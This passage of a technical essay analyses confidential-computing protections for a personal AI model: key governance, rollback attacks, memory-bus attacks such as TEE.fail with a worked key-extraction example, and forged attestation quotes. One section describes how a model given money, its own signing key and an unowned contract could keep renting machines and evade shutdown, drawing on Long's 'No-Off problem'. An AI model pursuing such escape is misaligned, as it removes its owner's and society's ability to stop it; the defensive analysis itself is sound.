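Two or more of Lit's four: 1.4%

Two or more of Phala's three: 0.7%

Either group: 1 − 0.986 × 0.993 ≈ 2.1%

These figures are too favourable because the signers within each group are not independent. Lit Protocol says it controls all four of its keys. It also says that no single party can push code to the live service. That is a fair claim about a rogue employee, but Lit as a company can produce two of its four signatures, and so can a court with the power to compel it.

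Lit also leaves old versions on the approved list until signers remove them, which lets engineers return quickly to an earlier release when a new one fails. But a host operator could also restart an old version with a known flaw, receive the keys and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and advise owners to withdraw access whenever they retire a version.

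Customers who distrust Lit's signers can run the same software under their own contract, with their own signers and a delay. Lit's updates then take effect only when those signers approve them.

### Delays, and contracts that nobody can change

A timelock delays an approved change before it takes effect. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours for live services, with five to seven signers from at least two organisations, at least two-thirds of whom must approve a change. If four of six signers must approve, the chance in the previous calculation falls to 0.009%. But the multisignature wallet and the timelock are optional, and without them one administrator's transaction takes effect immediately.

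A delay protects stored data only if somebody can cancel the change. The host operator may have already copied the encrypted disk by the time the owner sees a hostile approval, and she can't take that copy back. She needs to be able to cancel the approval without the thief who made it overruling her. One option is a separate key that can cancel approvals but not make them.

Phala's delay also applies to removals, even in an emergency. If researchers publish a flaw in an approved version, machines running that version can keep receiving keys for up to three days after the signers vote to stop them. Phala defends the delay on the grounds that it makes every change visible before it takes effect. A better rule for a personal model would delay additions but let removals take effect immediately. A thief who controlled the signers could then lock the owner out quickly, but would still have to wait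 to read anything.

The most drastic protection is for the owner to give up her power to change the contract. Zhou and colleagues build on the blockchain principle "Code is Law", which means that nobody can alter a program except under rules fixed in advance. If the owner transfers her application contract to an address that nobody controls, no thief, court or careless signer can approve another program.

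She also can't repair anything. A version with a flaw like those auditors found in dstack would keep its access to the keys indefinitely. If the contract lists only one machine and that machine's processor fails, no other machine can open the disk. Letting the contract accept any machine avoids this problem, but would include machines whose TEEs somebody later breaks.

Her contract may also be less fixed than it looks, because Dstack's contracts can use a proxy, a forwarding address that signers can point at new code. Even if she froze her own contract, she would still depend on Phala's shared one, whose list of system images can change. For most personal models, the drawbacks of freezing the contract seem to outweigh the benefits. Freezing makes more sense for a service whose users fear its operator more than they fear bugs.

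### Returning the model to an old state

The host operator supplies the model's disk, so it can carry out a rollback attack by supplying an old copy. Every block on the old copy is genuine data that the model encrypted with the right key, so the operator doesn't have to read the data or write any of its own. Suppose the owner tells her model on Monday to forget a conversation and to stop paying a certain supplier. If the host then restores Sunday's copy, the conversation is back in the model's memory and the payments resume.

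Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) assumes that a malicious host may access a virtual machine's disk before the machine first starts, and considers a host that replaces the whole system volume with its own. Dstack's measurements would detect a replaced operating system, but they do not cover the contents of the data disk, which change constantly.

Disk encryption doesn't help much. According to Phala's *FAQs*, LUKS, as dstack sets it up, hides the data but does not detect changes, so the file system has to detect them. ZFS, the default, keeps a checksum of every block and refuses to read a damaged one. The alternative, ext4, checks only its own metadata, not the contents of files. Neither detects that an entire disk has been replaced with an older copy, because the old checksums still match the old data.

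Zhou and colleagues recommend a counter that only goes up. The model adds one at each important change and saves the number with the encrypted data. When it starts, it compares the saved number with the last known value. If the saved number is 41 and the last known value is 42, the model stops.

The last known value has to be stored off the model's disk, somewhere the host can't roll it back. The owner's laptop could store it and send it with each connection, which protects her conversations but not payments that the model makes while the laptop is off. To protect those, the members of the key service could store the value and refuse to sign anything for a model that presents an older one. They would also catch a host that started two copies of the model from the same disk, since the second copy's value would soon be out of date. Dstack leaves it to each application's developer to add such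 a counter.

The list of approved programs has a similar weakness. The key service reads it from the blockchain through outside servers, and Phala warns in its threat model that these may return old or false records. A node that received an outdated list would still give keys to a version that the signers had since removed. Phala advises each service to compare several independent sources.

### When the owner loses her own access

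An owner who loses her wallet has no more control over the contract than a thief would. Her model would keep running on its current machine and would restart there, but she could not approve an update, move the model to another machine or transfer the contract to anyone else. When that machine failed, the disk would become unreadable.

She can prepare by transferring the contract to a wallet that needs two of three keys, perhaps one on her laptop, one in a safe and one with a relative. If each key has a 5% chance of theft and a separate 5% chance of loss, a thief has a 0.7% chance of getting control, and she has the same chance of losing it. With a single key, both chances would be 5%.

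An easier way to recover access is through an ordinary login. Lit Protocol lets a customer's account belong either to a wallet derived from the customer's login or to a governance contract, such as a multisignature wallet. With the login, an owner who forgets her password can reset it, but anyone who takes over her email probably could too. Lit also issues access keys with limited permissions, for example to run programs but not to create new signing keys. An owner could put a limited key on her phone and keep the credentials for full control at home.

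The weights are easy to recover if the owner kept the original 16 GB file. The stored memory is harder to recover because it changes every day. Dstack can back up the encrypted data anywhere, but opening the backup requires a key that the service releases under the same contract. The owner can guard against losing access to that key by having the model regularly export its memory, encrypted with a key that only she holds.

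Shutting the model down is harder than refusing it keys. Removing the model's hash from the contract stops the next key delivery but has no effect on a machine that already has the keys. The host operator can switch the machine off but may refuse. In that case, the owner can only cancel the model's logins, have the key service reject its signature requests, and stop paying the rent.

### Models that nobody can switch off

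Some developers want a model that no owner can shut down or redirect. Zhou and colleagues list autonomous AI agents as a use for dstack, and argue that such systems must limit their developers' power. Their worked example proves that a signing key originated inside a TEE. Someone sending money to an agent would want that proof, because a developer who also had the key could take the money, or sign in the agent's name and break its commitments.

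The same independence makes it hard to stop. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, discusses this danger for very large models that many paid participants train and run together. Long works at Pluralis Research and proposes such networks himself. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model on such a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it, so stopping it requires persuading nearly everyone to leave at about the same time. The money participants earn from the model gives them a reason to stay and newcomers a reason to join. A model that could influence people might also recruit more machines itself, and Long notes that it would not need to be self-aware to do so.

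Long sees one way for outsiders to stop training in an emergency. If the network checks only samples of its participants' work, outsiders could spend a great deal of money to join and submit bad contributions until the training failed. Efficient and nearly perfect checking would otherwise be welcome, but it would remove that option. Outsiders might then have to resort to physical action, such as cutting communications.

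Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of the approach, but argues that decentralisation reduces the overall danger. Shared ownership would keep a few companies or countries from controlling the most capable models and would ease the race between them. Public training data and methods would make planted behaviour easier to find. If no participant could extract the weights, nobody could privately remove the model's safeguards.

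These benefits are less certain than the risk. Public training data doesn't reveal everything a model has learned from it, so Long goes too far in writing that openness removes the whole category of hidden dangerous behaviour. The protection against private tampering depends on weights that nobody can extract, and he leaves the method of preventing extraction for later work. Competition could also continue between networks. The No-Off problem follows more directly from the design, since it requires only that enough participants prefer to carry on.

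The example model is far from this situation, because it runs on one machine that its host can unplug. It would come closer if its owner gave it money and its own signing key, let its contract accept any machine, and then gave up control of the contract. A program could then rent a new machine whenever a host shut the old one down, restore a backup and collect its keys, without having to persuade anyone.

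An owner can prevent this by keeping control of the contract and limiting what the model can spend. She could also write the contract so that each approval expires after, say, three months unless she renews it, and have the key service refuse both keys and signatures after that. An abandoned model would then no longer be able to pay or restart. The same would happen if an owner lost her wallet and didn't recover it before the approval expired.

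## Physical attacks on the memory bus

The rules for releasing a key all depend on quotes, which can be trusted only while the signing key inside the processor stays secret. In September and October 2025, two research teams published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that break into protected memory with cheap equipment attached to the memory bus. They require someone who can open the machine and control its software, as any host operator who owns their hardware can.

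### What Intel gave up for larger memory

Intel's first SGX processors, made for PCs, gave each small block of protected memory a counter that went up at every write. The counter affected the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced different ciphertexts. To stop an attacker from putting back an old block together with its old counter, the processor checked the counters against a tree of further counters, whose top level stayed inside the chip.

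The tree did not suit servers. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, but also takes up memory and gives the processor more to fetch. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes Intel's redesign as a way to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Covering that 2,048-fold increase with the tree would have taken four more levels. The weights in the example alone are 32 times the old limit.

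Intel therefore dropped the tree and its counters. Its server processors use AES-XTS, a standard encryption method whose output depends on the data, a secret key and the data's address. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address produces the same ciphertext until the machine restarts with a new key. Ciphertext also repeats on AMD's processors. AMD's memory encryption also uses AES-XTS, according to *YAVIN* (2026), a design for encrypting data inside memory chips.

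Without the tree, the processor also lost its protection against an attacker who alters data on the bus or puts back an old block. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for larger protected memories, points out that a check value stored beside each block doesn't stop the second attack, because the attacker can restore the old block and its old check value together.

Intel disclosed these losses at the time. Johnson and colleagues list the server version as giving no protection against physical tampering or replay. They list it as still protecting secrecy, but a footnote limits this to attackers who see the ciphertext only once, rather than as the data changes. Intel (2026), a technical paper on memory protection, now lists secrecy protection as "partial".

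### Finding a key without decrypting anything

A small example shows why repeated ciphertext is dangerous. A program signs a message with the private key 7, using the same arithmetic modulo 13 as before. Each signature also needs a fresh secret number k, and the program draws k = 11. It works through k in base 4, where 11 has the digits 2 and 3 (2 × 4 + 3). For each digit, it copies one of four publicly known values to the same place in memory.

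While preparing, the program copied all four values to that place in order. Somebody watching the bus saw only ciphertext, but could write down which one belonged to which digit:

| Digit | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|
| 0 | F3 |
| 1 | 08 |
| 2 | A6 |
| 3 | 5D |

During the signing, the observer sees A6 and then 5D. The digits are 2 and 3, so the observer learns that k is 11 without decrypting anything.

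The rest is school algebra. The finished signature is public, and consists of two numbers, r = 2 and s = 10. The message's hash is 5. The signing method guarantees that

s × k = hash + r × private key (mod 13)

The left side is 10 × 11 = 110, which equals 6 modulo 13. Subtracting the hash gives 1, so twice the private key equals 1 modulo 13. The key is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14, which equals 1 modulo 13. If the encryption had changed at every write, the observer would have seen six unrelated ciphertexts and learned nothing.

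Real keys are far longer, but signing programs still process them in small pieces and choose among a few known values for each piece. Programmers often write such code to take the same time whatever the key is, which stops attackers from working out the key by timing the program. This doesn't protect against the attack described here, because the copied values still differ.

The method works on data with few possible values. Model weights are a poor target because AES-XTS encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and the eight 16-bit weights in each block have too many possible combinations to list. A thief would do better to extract a small key and use it to obtain the disk key.

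### From DDR4 to DDR5

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) had already attached equipment to the memory bus in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recording which addresses an SGX program used. The encryption still had counters then, so the encrypted data revealed nothing, but the addresses were unencrypted. The pattern of addresses leaked confidential data from a spelling checker and a database cache. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for such a set-up in earlier work, and operators of TEE networks had often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a laboratory.

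WireTap, an attack published by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University on 30 September 2025, passively reads the bus and builds a dictionary of ciphertexts like the one above. The researchers used it against SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory, and obtained a key that signed SGX quotes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 and the attack time at under 45 minutes.

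Battering RAM, developed by a team led by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also works on DDR4. It is an active attack in which a device on the bus redirects the processor's requests from one memory address to another. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

Redirection is so powerful on SGX because the processor encrypts all enclaves with one key. If an attacker runs their own enclave and redirects its addresses to the victim's memory, the processor decrypts the victim's data and delivers it to the attacker. Johnson and colleagues foresaw this in 2021. They could find no hardware that would detect it on a running machine, so Intel's firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same memory location. Intel and AMD also released software fixes after the Leuven team's earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024. A device can pass such checks by behaving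 normally during start-up and redirecting addresses only afterwards.

On 28 October, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers published TEE.fail, which extends WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Like WireTap, the attack only reads data on the memory bus, and it cost them under $1,000 with second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could use. The Ritual engineer estimates that it takes about 15 minutes.

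| Attack | Method | Equipment | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Reads the bus | Under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, third generation (SGX) | A key for signing quotes |
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory requests | Under €50 | Intel Xeon, third generation (SGX), and AMD (SEV-SNP) | Power to read and write protected SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | Reads the bus | Under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, fifth generation (SGX and TDX), and AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Intel's certification key for the machine, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

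Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's announcement, extends the list of affected processors to the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6.

On AMD, the researchers took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not extract the processor's attestation key. AMD's ciphertext hiding does not protect against equipment attached to the memory bus. For the owner of a personal model, this puts at risk the keys the model uses to sign payments and messages, as well as the private key behind its encrypted connections. A thief who had that private key could carry out the relay attack on attested connections without waiting for a software bug to leak it.

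### What a forger can prove

Intel certifies a provisioning certification key for each machine. That key certifies the machine's attestation key, which signs the quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key by watching the machine produce a single quote. With it, they could create their own attestation keys and sign any quote on any computer, including one without a TEE.

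The researchers took the key from a machine that Intel's verification rated UpToDate, its highest status. One of their forged TDX quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still received that rating, because the rating concerns the machine's keys and updates. The verifier is responsible for checking the measurements, but a forger can copy the approved ones.

In the example, a dishonest host operator could use the key like this:

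1. The operator extracts the provisioning certification key from the machine that the owner rents.
2. An ordinary program sends the key service a forged quote. It contains the approved measurements and a public key that belongs to the operator.
3. Each member of the service checks Intel's signatures, the firmware version, the measurements and the machine's identifier. Everything matches, including the identifier, because the stolen key does belong to the approved machine.
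4. The service encrypts the disk key for the operator, who decrypts the 16 GB of weights.

The owner's list of machines does not protect against an attack by someone who runs one of the listed machines. Intel could revoke the machine's certificate, but only after somebody discovered that the key had leaked.

The operator can then run the model on an ordinary machine, read every prompt, and send the owner's laptop a forged quote whenever it requests one. A GPU report does not expose the deception. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA confidential computing attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own machine. A hash should tie the GPU's report to the quote, but a forger can fill it in without running any approved software.

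Software alone can also extract keys, without any equipment. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan (7003 series) processors that extracted the secret seed of their attestation keys. AMD derives a different attestation key from that seed for each firmware version. Anyone with the seed can therefore sign as if the newest firmware were installed, so requiring a minimum firmware version no longer protects an owner whose host has extracted the seed.

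### The networks the researchers tested

The two teams chose different targets. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers used WireTap to attack four working blockchain services, including Phala and Secret Network. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged quote and received the consensus seed, the shared secret on which the network's encryption depends.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used a different method to obtain Secret Network's master key. They monitored the memory bus while a node's own enclave was working and recovered that node's private key, which was enough to obtain the master key. The attack bypassed the attestation system, so a network could repair attestation completely and still lose its secrets to one operator with a device on the bus. Dstack's key service has the same weakness if its nodes hold whole copies of the root key.

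BuilderNet, a Flashbots project, assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum inside TDX. It handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month, and users rely on the TEE to keep operators from seeing orders early. Chuang and colleagues showed, on a laboratory instance rather than the live service, that a malicious operator could extract the configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. A forged quote also passed the checks of Automata, a company that verifies Intel quotes on blockchains, on a test network.

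The demonstration on dstack is the closest to an attack on a personal model. The researchers took two applications built on dstack, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, and ran them without a TEE. Both passed the attestation checks, including NVIDIA's. The operator could read a user's entire conversation in the chat interface, even though the user would have seen a valid proof that nobody could.

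### A dispute about scope

Intel and AMD both say they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection AES-XTS offers, refers to its 2021 paper, and did not plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. Intel also told the researchers that microcode updates, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, cannot change the memory encryption in current chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no countermeasures to Battering RAM, for the same reason as with TEE.fail.

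The vendors are right that neither of them offered protection against physical attacks. Permissionless networks relied on that protection anyway, because they admitted any machine with a valid quote, wherever it was. Daniel Genkin, who worked on WireTap and TEE.fail, says in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement. WireTap concludes that networks should not let just anyone join as a trusted node.

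Flashbots answered that BuilderNet was safe because its operators may only run nodes in approved cloud environments. BuilderNet also checks each node's network address against a list, so a forged quote would not be enough to join. This seems a fair defence of the live service, which the researchers did not attack. But Flashbots thereby concedes their main point, since BuilderNet's protection from TEE.fail comes from the cloud provider's physical security and a list of approved operators. Flashbots accepts that it will need proof of a machine's location before it can open the network to everyone.

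The Ritual engineer argues that an interposition attack in a large provider's data centre is hard to conceal. Somebody has to bring in the equipment, get past biometric checks, install it on a live server and retrieve the data, and several people may notice. An anonymous operator with a server at home needs no help and can take as long as necessary. Renting from a large cloud provider therefore greatly reduces this risk for a personal model, but the owner has to trust the provider's staff. The networks that published responses either already required more than a valid attestation quote for admission or added such requirements afterwards.

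### Countermeasures in hardware and software

Some Intel servers can already partly resist these attacks by using what Intel calls cryptographic integrity mode. The processor computes a check value of about 28 bits for each 64 bytes of memory and verifies it on every read. The check covers the address as well as the data, so a block from the wrong place should fail. Intel says this gives additional protection against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. The check values take up space otherwise used for error correction, so turning the mode on makes memory somewhat less reliable.

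The mode does nothing against WireTap or TEE.fail, because reading the bus changes nothing that a check could catch. Intel's paper, revised in April 2026, gives these ratings for physical attacks:

| Physical attack | Ordinary mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Partial protection | Partial protection |
| Altering data | None | Partial protection |
| Putting back old data | None | None |

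For attacks that only read memory, Intel suggests that programs mix random numbers into sensitive values before writing them, so that the ciphertext varies even though the encryption is deterministic. The program has to draw new random numbers at each write, since adding them once only makes the attacker's dictionary larger. It also needs space to store them. This is practical for a few keys in a carefully written program. The owner of a personal model can't do much with the advice herself, because the key whose loss would do the most damage belongs to Intel's own attestation software.

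A lasting fix needs new memory hardware. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes that the processor and each memory module agree on a secret key every time the machine starts, and use it to authenticate the data sent between them. A device on the wires could then no longer alter or replay data without being detected, but the owner would have to trust the module's maker as well as the processor's. Chuang and colleagues consider it an open research problem to make encryption vary with each write at the memory sizes servers now need. They expect attacks on the bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

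A more ambitious project starts with the signing key. The Trustless TEE Initiative, launched by Flashbots, supports research on chips that do not store the key. They regenerate it when needed from tiny physical variations in their silicon, and probing tends to destroy those variations. The Ritual engineer describes the work on the signing chip as a four-year programme. A complete processor of this kind still needs a feasibility study.

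## Deciding which machines may join the network

Until better chips exist, protecting a network from physical attacks requires knowing who holds each machine. An attestation quote doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage.

An attestation quote does not include a custody endorsement, which is a signed statement of who physically holds a machine and where it is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* argues that an ordinary business hardly needs one, because it has a contract with its cloud provider and can sue. The members of a key service have no contract with the host of the example model and receive only a quote from an internet address.

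An endorsement tells the owner which company is guarding the machine, but doesn't make the hardware any harder to attack. She still has to judge whether that company will prevent physical access to the machine's memory. A reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its author, the Ritual engineer, replied that custody is what those companies can supply today, and that the remaining task is to let others supply it too.

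### Lists of approved processors

The strictest remedy Chuang and colleagues suggest is to give secrets only to particular processors known to be in safe places. With Intel TDX, these processors are easy to identify because the Intel-signed certificate that comes with each quote contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a number unique to the machine.

For one person with one rented server, the list of machines in dstack's application contract may be enough. The list keeps her model in the building of a hosting company she trusts if that company confirms the server's identifying number, but if she copies the number from a stranger's attestation quote, the list only keeps her model with the stranger. A network with hundreds of machines needs a person or company to confirm the numbers, and whoever does this decides which machines may join.

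### What the large clouds sign

Cloud providers know which machines are theirs, so they are the obvious parties to vouch for them. The three largest do it differently:

| Cloud | Evidence that the machine is the provider's | What outsiders cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | One document, signed by Amazon, that also contains the software measurements | Amazon's isolation, which does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's does |
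| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft's certificate for the virtual machine's virtual security chip | Whether the lowest layer of software matches its published source |
| Google Cloud, with Intel TDX | A public registry of Google's machines | What the start-up firmware does, because Google has not published its source |

Nitro is the simplest to check but requires the most trust. An Amazon employee with physical access could defeat it, and the Ritual engineer does not consider it a TEE.

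On Azure, the first TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, which then measures the customer's system. Customers can also have Microsoft's attestation service check the hardware's evidence. *TEE engineering Part 1* (2024) points out that they then verify Microsoft's signature on the result instead of the evidence itself.

Google has changed most recently. When the Ritual engineer surveyed the providers in mid-2026, Google signed the measurements of its firmware but nothing that tied a TDX quote to its buildings. Anyone could download the firmware, run it on their own TDX server, and get a quote that looked like one from Google. Flashbots has since reported that Google offers a "provenance check". The verifier takes the PPID from the quote's certificate and looks it up in Google's registry of confidential hosts. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* lists the commands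 for this.

The registry should stop the basement server, whose PPID is not in it, but it does nothing about the firmware. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how to confirm that the firmware is Google's, which helps only if the owner trusts Google to have written it honestly. Google also runs a service that checks attestation reports for customers, but this offers little to an owner who is worried about Google, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends it only "if your trust model allows it".

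Key services can use these statements directly. According to Phala, the key service in dstack-cloud accepts TDX evidence from Google's cloud and Nitro evidence from Amazon's before it sends any keys.

### Intel's ownership endorsement

Each of those schemes works for one company's cloud. Intel has designed a common format, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, that any hosting company could sign. Flashbots describes how it works:

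1. A hosting company records the permanent number of every processor it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a second number, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID). A factory reset replaces this number. Intel signs a document that links the PIID to the processors inside the server.
3. The company confirms that those processors are in its inventory, then signs a statement that the machine with this PIID belongs to it.
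4. The owner's laptop compares the PIID in the machine's quote with the one in the statement.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a format in which a small data centre, or someone running a server in a basement, could vouch for their machines on the same terms as Amazon. Each user decides whose signatures to accept, so a network that adopts the format still needs a list, but of trusted hosting companies instead of trusted machines.

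The endorsement also depends on good record-keeping. Flashbots warns that a stolen server keeps its PIID if nobody resets it, and that a dishonest company could quietly sell endorsed machines to an attacker. In *Mind the Gap*, a short workshop paper with the same title as the Flashbots article, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) call this kind of proof a snapshot because it reflects the provider's inventory at one moment.

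Intel's software gives endorsements a default lifetime of five years, and the format has no way to revoke individual endorsements. A server that its provider sold after one year without a reset could therefore pass as a data-centre machine for another four years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and a factory reset whenever a machine changes hands.

Resetting a server after a key theft gives it a new identity, but a thief who extracted the old signing key could keep presenting the old identity and its endorsement. To stop this, either Intel has to revoke the old key's certificate or the verifier has to accept only endorsements that the provider still lists.

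The scheme is not ready for ordinary use. The July 2026 format is a draft that expires in January 2027. Benny_Intel wrote in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, an announcement on Intel's forum, that Intel has released a first version of the software for creating endorsements, but that it only extracts the identifying numbers. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* now links to that software. None of the mid-sized hosts in the Ritual engineer's survey signed endorsements for their machines, and the engineer expected them to wait until Intel builds the endorsement into the quote. AMD had announced no equivalent.

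### Witnesses instead of a company's signature

Proof of Cloud is an alliance of companies that vouch for machines whose hosts can't or won't vouch for them. Secret Network, NEAR, Oasis and the privacy company Nillion announced it alongside their responses to TEE.fail, and Phala also takes part. zkVerify (2025), which joined later, describes the aim as a shared public registry that links hardware to verified physical locations.

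The plan has three levels, and only the first was operating in mid-2026:

- At Level 1, people confirm that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control. The owner has to trust the witnesses, and somebody has to repeat the work for every processor.
- Level 2 replaces the witness with a second chip, using a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA).
- Level 3 would monitor machines continuously.

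DCEA relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records what software the host loaded. The chip creates a signing key that works only while the host is running approved software. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its own quote. A verifier sends fresh random numbers to the TPM and the virtual machine, and checks that their signed answers match and arrive quickly. If an attacker runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the TPM's requests to a server in a data centre, the verifier should detect a mismatch or a delay.

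Unlike Intel's endorsement, DCEA covers the hypervisor. This matters because a host can carry out some attacks, such as single-stepping a virtual machine, in software on a properly endorsed server. DCEA requires the provider to give customers access to the TPM and to support a measured start-up of the host. Flashbots, which designed DCEA, has a prototype on Google Cloud and acknowledges that many providers do not meet these requirements.

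The alliance's tools do not yet match its publicity. iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, a promotional page, compares the registry to the identification numbers on cars and promises that several independent members must approve each machine. The Ritual engineer found that anyone could submit a quote for checking on the website, but nobody could yet query the registry, and smart contracts could not use it. For now, an owner who relies on Proof of Cloud has to trust what the members say.

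### Targon

Two networks that rent out GPUs for AI show what admission looks like without a custody check. The first is Targon, run by Manifold Labs. In July 2026 Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, a paper by staff of Manifold and Intel, described it as permissionless, with anonymous and unverified hardware providers. A machine joins like this:

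1. An operator with a suitable Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs asks Targon for a virtual machine.
2. Targon copies a standard Linux system, encrypts the copy with a new random key, and calculates the measurements it should produce. A key broker service stores both.
3. The operator downloads the encrypted system and starts it. A small program in the start-up files sends a quote to the key broker, which has Intel's verification service check it.
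4. If the measurements match, the broker releases the disk key. It also records the machine's internet address and refuses later requests from any other.
5. The machine joins a private network, where a scheduling system called Kubernetes assigns it customers' work.

About every 72 minutes, validators send each machine a fresh random number and demand a new quote, which includes a report from the GPUs. Machines that fail get no more work. Robert Myers, Manifold's chief executive, says in an earlier version of the paper by Patidar and colleagues that this means the network doesn't have to rely on operators' reputations.

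The central weakness is that Patidar and colleagues assume an operator with full physical control of the machine cannot forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail showed that physical control makes this forgery possible on the fifth-generation Xeons that Targon names as suitable hardware. An operator who extracted the signing key from their own server could answer from the right address, with the right number, every 72 minutes. Patidar and colleagues report no test of the network against such an operator.

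The paper also doesn't list Targon as either a trusted or an untrusted party. Targon's software creates every disk key and system image, so customers have to trust Manifold with both. Having many validators adds only limited independence, because they can't access Intel's verification service and pass each quote to Targon's key broker. Customers could not yet check a machine themselves, and the paper leaves that feature for future work.

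Under the address rule, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible if the operator's internet address changes for any reason. The owner of a personal model would then lose any stored memory that she had not backed up elsewhere.

### Chutes

The second network, Chutes, also calls its operators "anonymous and permissionless" in *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025). Agar, a Chutes engineer, writes in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* that a confidential virtual machine must pass attestation to unlock its disk, again when the operator adds it to the network, and again for every program a customer deploys on it.

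Chutes and Targon connect untrusted machines in different ways. Targon puts them all in one private network under one Kubernetes system. Agar considered and rejected this arrangement because a single compromised machine might reach work on the others. On Chutes, each server runs its own small cluster, with its own credentials and no channel to other servers. The operator can't open a program's container or read the logs of private work. Chutes' design seems safer for someone who fears the host operator, because it limits the damage when one machine's protection fails.

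Chutes machines also accept only programs that the company's own build system has signed, which stops an operator from adding software that records prompts. This means every customer has to trust Chutes as a software supplier. Agar writes that the design prevents the company from reading customers' data, but that is true only as long as Chutes doesn't sign a program that lets it do so.

Outsiders can check part of this because Chutes publishes its TEE software and the measurements it accepts, and users can download a machine's quote and GPU evidence. However, the builds are not yet reproducible, and in December 2025 the company said that some of its other security components were closed-source.

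Agar lists separate disk keys for each virtual machine's system volume as future work, which suggests that machines now share one. If so, an operator who obtained the key with a forged quote might open or alter the system volumes of other machines. Agar names Intel and NVIDIA among the parties that customers must still trust. Neither account describes a check on who holds a machine, although Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer.

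### Consumer Macs

Darkbloom, a project of Eigen Labs, tries to widen participation further by running AI models on ordinary Apple computers. Apple's device-management system attests that each computer is a genuine Mac, and the Secure Enclave, a separate part of Apple's chip, protects its keys.

The model runs outside the Secure Enclave and relies on macOS for protection. macOS security settings are meant to stop the computer's owner from reading a running program's memory. The Ritual engineer compares the strength of this barrier to that of a hardened Linux container, an ordinary way of separating programs on a server. Unlike TDX, this setup has no hardware memory encryption, so a flaw in macOS could expose the weights and prompts.

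Eigen Labs also runs the central coordinator, and its licence reserves all rights to the source code. A host operator is a serious threat to a personal model because they own the Mac, have unlimited time with it and need only one flaw in macOS. Darkbloom looks better suited to prompts that its users would not mind a stranger reading.

### The retreat from open admission

After the attacks of 2025, Chuang and colleagues observed networks moving towards location checks and lists of approved processors. The Ritual engineer went further, saying, "Everyone moved to permissioned. Or was already there." The networks' published responses support this, and none promised to stay open to anyone with an attestation quote.

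The claim is too broad if it covers networks that published no response. Targon still described itself as permissionless nine months after TEE.fail. The rules now range widely:

| Network | Who can join |
|---|---|
| BuilderNet | Approved operators at listed addresses |
| Secret Network | Machines on Azure automatically; others after approval or a vote |
| Marlin Oyster, a network for renting protected machines | Operators using AWS Nitro |
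| Chutes | Registered operators whose machines pass attestation |
| Targon | Any operator whose machine passes attestation |

Secret Network and Marlin Oyster compromise by letting anyone join without the network's approval, but only with a machine in a cloud whose owner vouches for it with a digital signature. They are permissionless only if having to rent from Microsoft or Amazon doesn't count as needing permission. The requirement also concentrates the machines enough that one company could shut them all down.

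Programs that accept a quote without any other check are vulnerable in the same way as Targon. Many other projects rely on Automata's quote-checking contracts, and the forged quote that passed on Automata's test network would have passed for any project that checked nothing else. Some of these projects add their own lists of approved software or addresses, but only the address lists help against a forged quote.

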